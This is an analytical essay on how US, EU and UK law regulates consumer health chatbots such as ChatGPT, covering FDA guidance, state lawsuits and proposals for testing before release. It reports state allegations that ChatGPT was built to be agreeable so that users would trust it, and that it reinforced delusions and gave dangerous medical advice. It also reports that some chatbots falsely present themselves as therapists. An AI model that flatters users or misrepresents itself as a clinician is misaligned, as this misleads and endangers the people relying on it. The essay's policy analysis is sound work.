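The FDA revised two relevant guidance documents on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency didn't ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

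One document covers decision-support software, which helps someone make a medical decision. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts this software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for its recommendations.

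A chatbot for the public fails the third condition. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, confirms that software functions which give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". But the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA adds that it will keep applying its existing policies to such software. Under those policies, it chooses not to enforce the rules for some products it considers low-risk. A company can therefore argue either that its chatbot has no medical purpose or that the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for it.

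The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, even when the user is a doctor. It doesn't plan to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation.

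This makes the regulation of general chatbots look odd. A program built to warn doctors that an asthma patient may collapse tonight would need to meet FDA requirements, while a general chatbot can, without any review, tell the patient to wait until tomorrow. The patient is much less able than a doctor to notice the mistake.

The other document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for healthy living. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease isn't a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. If the software links lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA generally doesn't enforce the device rules.

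The January revision extended the wellness policy to more products that use sensors on the skin to estimate measurements such as blood pressure. These products must not "prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management". Telling someone to go to the emergency department now prompts a specific clinical action, so a triage tool would be unlikely to qualify.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful but may not describe the reading as abnormal. They expect this to confuse people. It also seems bad for safety-netting, because someone who hears only that a visit "may be helpful" has less reason to go than someone who learns what is wrong.

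### The European and British tests

The EU and the UK also define medical devices by their intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, that purpose comes from the manufacturer's labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use a similar test. Both tests give more weight to the manufacturer's words than the US test does, which helps a company that consistently denies that its product has a medical purpose.

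A company that claims a medical purpose for its software takes on heavier duties. As adopted, the EU regulation puts software in its highest risk class if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment that could cause death. Emergency triage could easily qualify. OpenAI kept the original ChatGPT Health out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The rules therefore delayed a product labelled for health, but people in those places could still describe their symptoms to ordinary ChatGPT and be harmed by triage errors.

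### A licensing exam for software

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance. It invited comments until 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating each device on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, through directing the user's actions, to acting with no human supervision. The second is how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that listed the causes of wheezing would rate low on the first scale. One that told a wheezing person to stay at home would rate higher on the first scale and high on the second, because the person could die if the advice was wrong.

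For devices that pose enough risk, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The software would first undergo standardised tests of knowledge and safety. The developer would then check it under more realistic conditions, perhaps with actors playing patients, with past messages from real patients, or alongside normal care without anyone acting on its advice. The British experiment by Bean and colleagues supports including this second stage, because models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users did.

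Lenz mainly objects that the paper doesn't explain how to set the pass mark for software whose answers vary. Setting one for triage would require judging how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. The threshold rule is a way to apply that judgement, which someone has to make first.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Lenz, the agency has suggested this approach for other devices but has been reluctant to adopt it.

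None of this would affect a general chatbot unless the FDA treated it as a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. On this point, his position would help ChatGPT's users more, because they ask about the same symptoms however the product is marketed.

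### Lawsuits by state governments

State attorneys general have relied on consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, helped people plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The state also accuses the company of playing down dangerous errors (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida has a separate criminal investigation under way into a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT before a university shooting.

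On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in state court. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages.

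OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that "many other AI products lack". It also said it would work with states on industry-wide policies.

The states still have to prove these allegations. Levy's account gives no example of the medical advice, and most of the claims it describes concern children, self-harm and violence. Because of the choice of law, a state could win by showing that OpenAI misled people about risks it knew of, without establishing how often ChatGPT misses emergencies. The remedy might then be a clearer warning, with no change to the advice itself. But such lawsuits can also change products. Meta agreed in August to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

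In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they limit harm to children. Such orders collect information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using terms that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. OpenAI supports a ban on AI systems presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

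Such a ban protects people from being deceived about who is answering, but a chatbot that discloses that it is software can still advise someone having a heart attack to rest. Martin and Peile describe most state AI laws so far as narrow. Some may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

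A lawsuit by the Florida pastor Scott Winters goes further, accusing OpenAI of both negligence and practising medicine without a licence, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. If a court accepted the claim of unlicensed practice, companies could be liable for individual advice about diagnosis and treatment even if the FDA never classed their chatbots as medical devices.

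### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI has asked for changes to medical device regulation twice in 2026. In January, it urged the FDA to create a clear route to market for consumer AI medical devices. Its main complaint was that the FDA normally reviews devices one disease at a time. For a chatbot, the FDA could therefore require data on every disease a user might mention, which OpenAI called neither feasible nor necessary.

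The April paper is more detailed. OpenAI wants the FDA to state when AI software is exempt, and to let developers of general systems show safety through representative cases and monitoring after release. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, time-limited trials in which states relax some of their rules under supervision. Regulators could stop a trial if the risk became unacceptable, and the FDA would still oversee medical devices.

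Experts told the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, that the proposals sound reasonable but disproportionately benefit OpenAI. One of them, David Blumenthal, said the company was "trying to have their cake and eat it too". OpenAI's request for a route to market for consumer medical devices is in tension with its position that ChatGPT's health features are not for diagnosis.

OpenAI is right that testing every disease is impractical, but this is a weak reason not to test emergencies one by one. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of cases of a particular illness. If the chatbot makes no mistakes, the test needs 59 cases, because a chatbot that missed 5% would get through 59 cases without an error slightly less than 5% of the time:

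0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

At 59 cases per illness, testing a chatbot on a thousand illnesses would require 59,000 cases, while testing it on forty illnesses that can kill or disable someone within a day would require 2,360. The cases would have to differ from one another, unlike the 16 near-copies of each patient in the Mount Sinai test. The regulator would also need plenty of harmless cases, or a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

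### Testing before release and after every update

The best argument for testing chatbots before release is that a popular chatbot's mistakes reach millions of people at once, and later corrections don't help those already harmed. Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, similarly warned that the FDA's January changes could let many AI tools for clinicians enter clinics without vetting.

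A single test isn't enough, though, because companies can replace models quickly. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI replaced the model it gave free users after about two months. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to recheck a device when they change its design, but Lenz notes that generative AI can change continuously or get worse without any distinct update. The FDA's paper suggests retesting regularly and having clinicians review samples of answers. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may also have to cover the underlying model, which often belongs to another company.

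Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates. Independent testers would have less reason than companies to publish only favorable results. Most of the expense would be paying physicians to write and rate the cases. Testers could reuse the cases for each model if they kept them secret from developers. They would also need to test the finished product with the company's own instructions in place.

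Groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have their own interest in who does this evaluation, but their argument is even stronger for a chatbot used at home, where no clinician sees the advice before the patient does.

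### Reporting incidents

Medical device manufacturers in the US must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days. A similar duty for chatbot companies would make it easier to spot an error that affects many people. If three hospitals reported patients whose stroke symptoms a chatbot had attributed to migraine, the company could look for the same reply in other conversations and correct the model for everyone.

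Reports would not give an error rate, for the same reasons that lawsuits and case reports don't. To be useful, each report would need to include the conversation and the medical findings, which the patient would have to agree to share.

### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter regulation argue that delay also harms people. In *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason welcomes the January guidance for letting more health products reach consumers and cites an estimate that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in US healthcare. That estimate covers AI across the whole health system, so it doesn't show the value of letting chatbots give triage advice.

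A rule that made chatbots refuse questions about symptoms until a regulator approved them could leave some people who live far from a hospital worse off, even if the chatbots miss some emergencies. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from parts of the US more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Many were probably about insurance or long-standing conditions, but some people in those places have nobody else to ask at night.

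The argument is much stronger against rules that block access than against a duty to test emergency advice and publish the results, because a company could meet that duty while keeping its chatbot available. The cost would still matter to small developers and to groups that release free models, so a regulator might reasonably start with the few chatbots that most people use.
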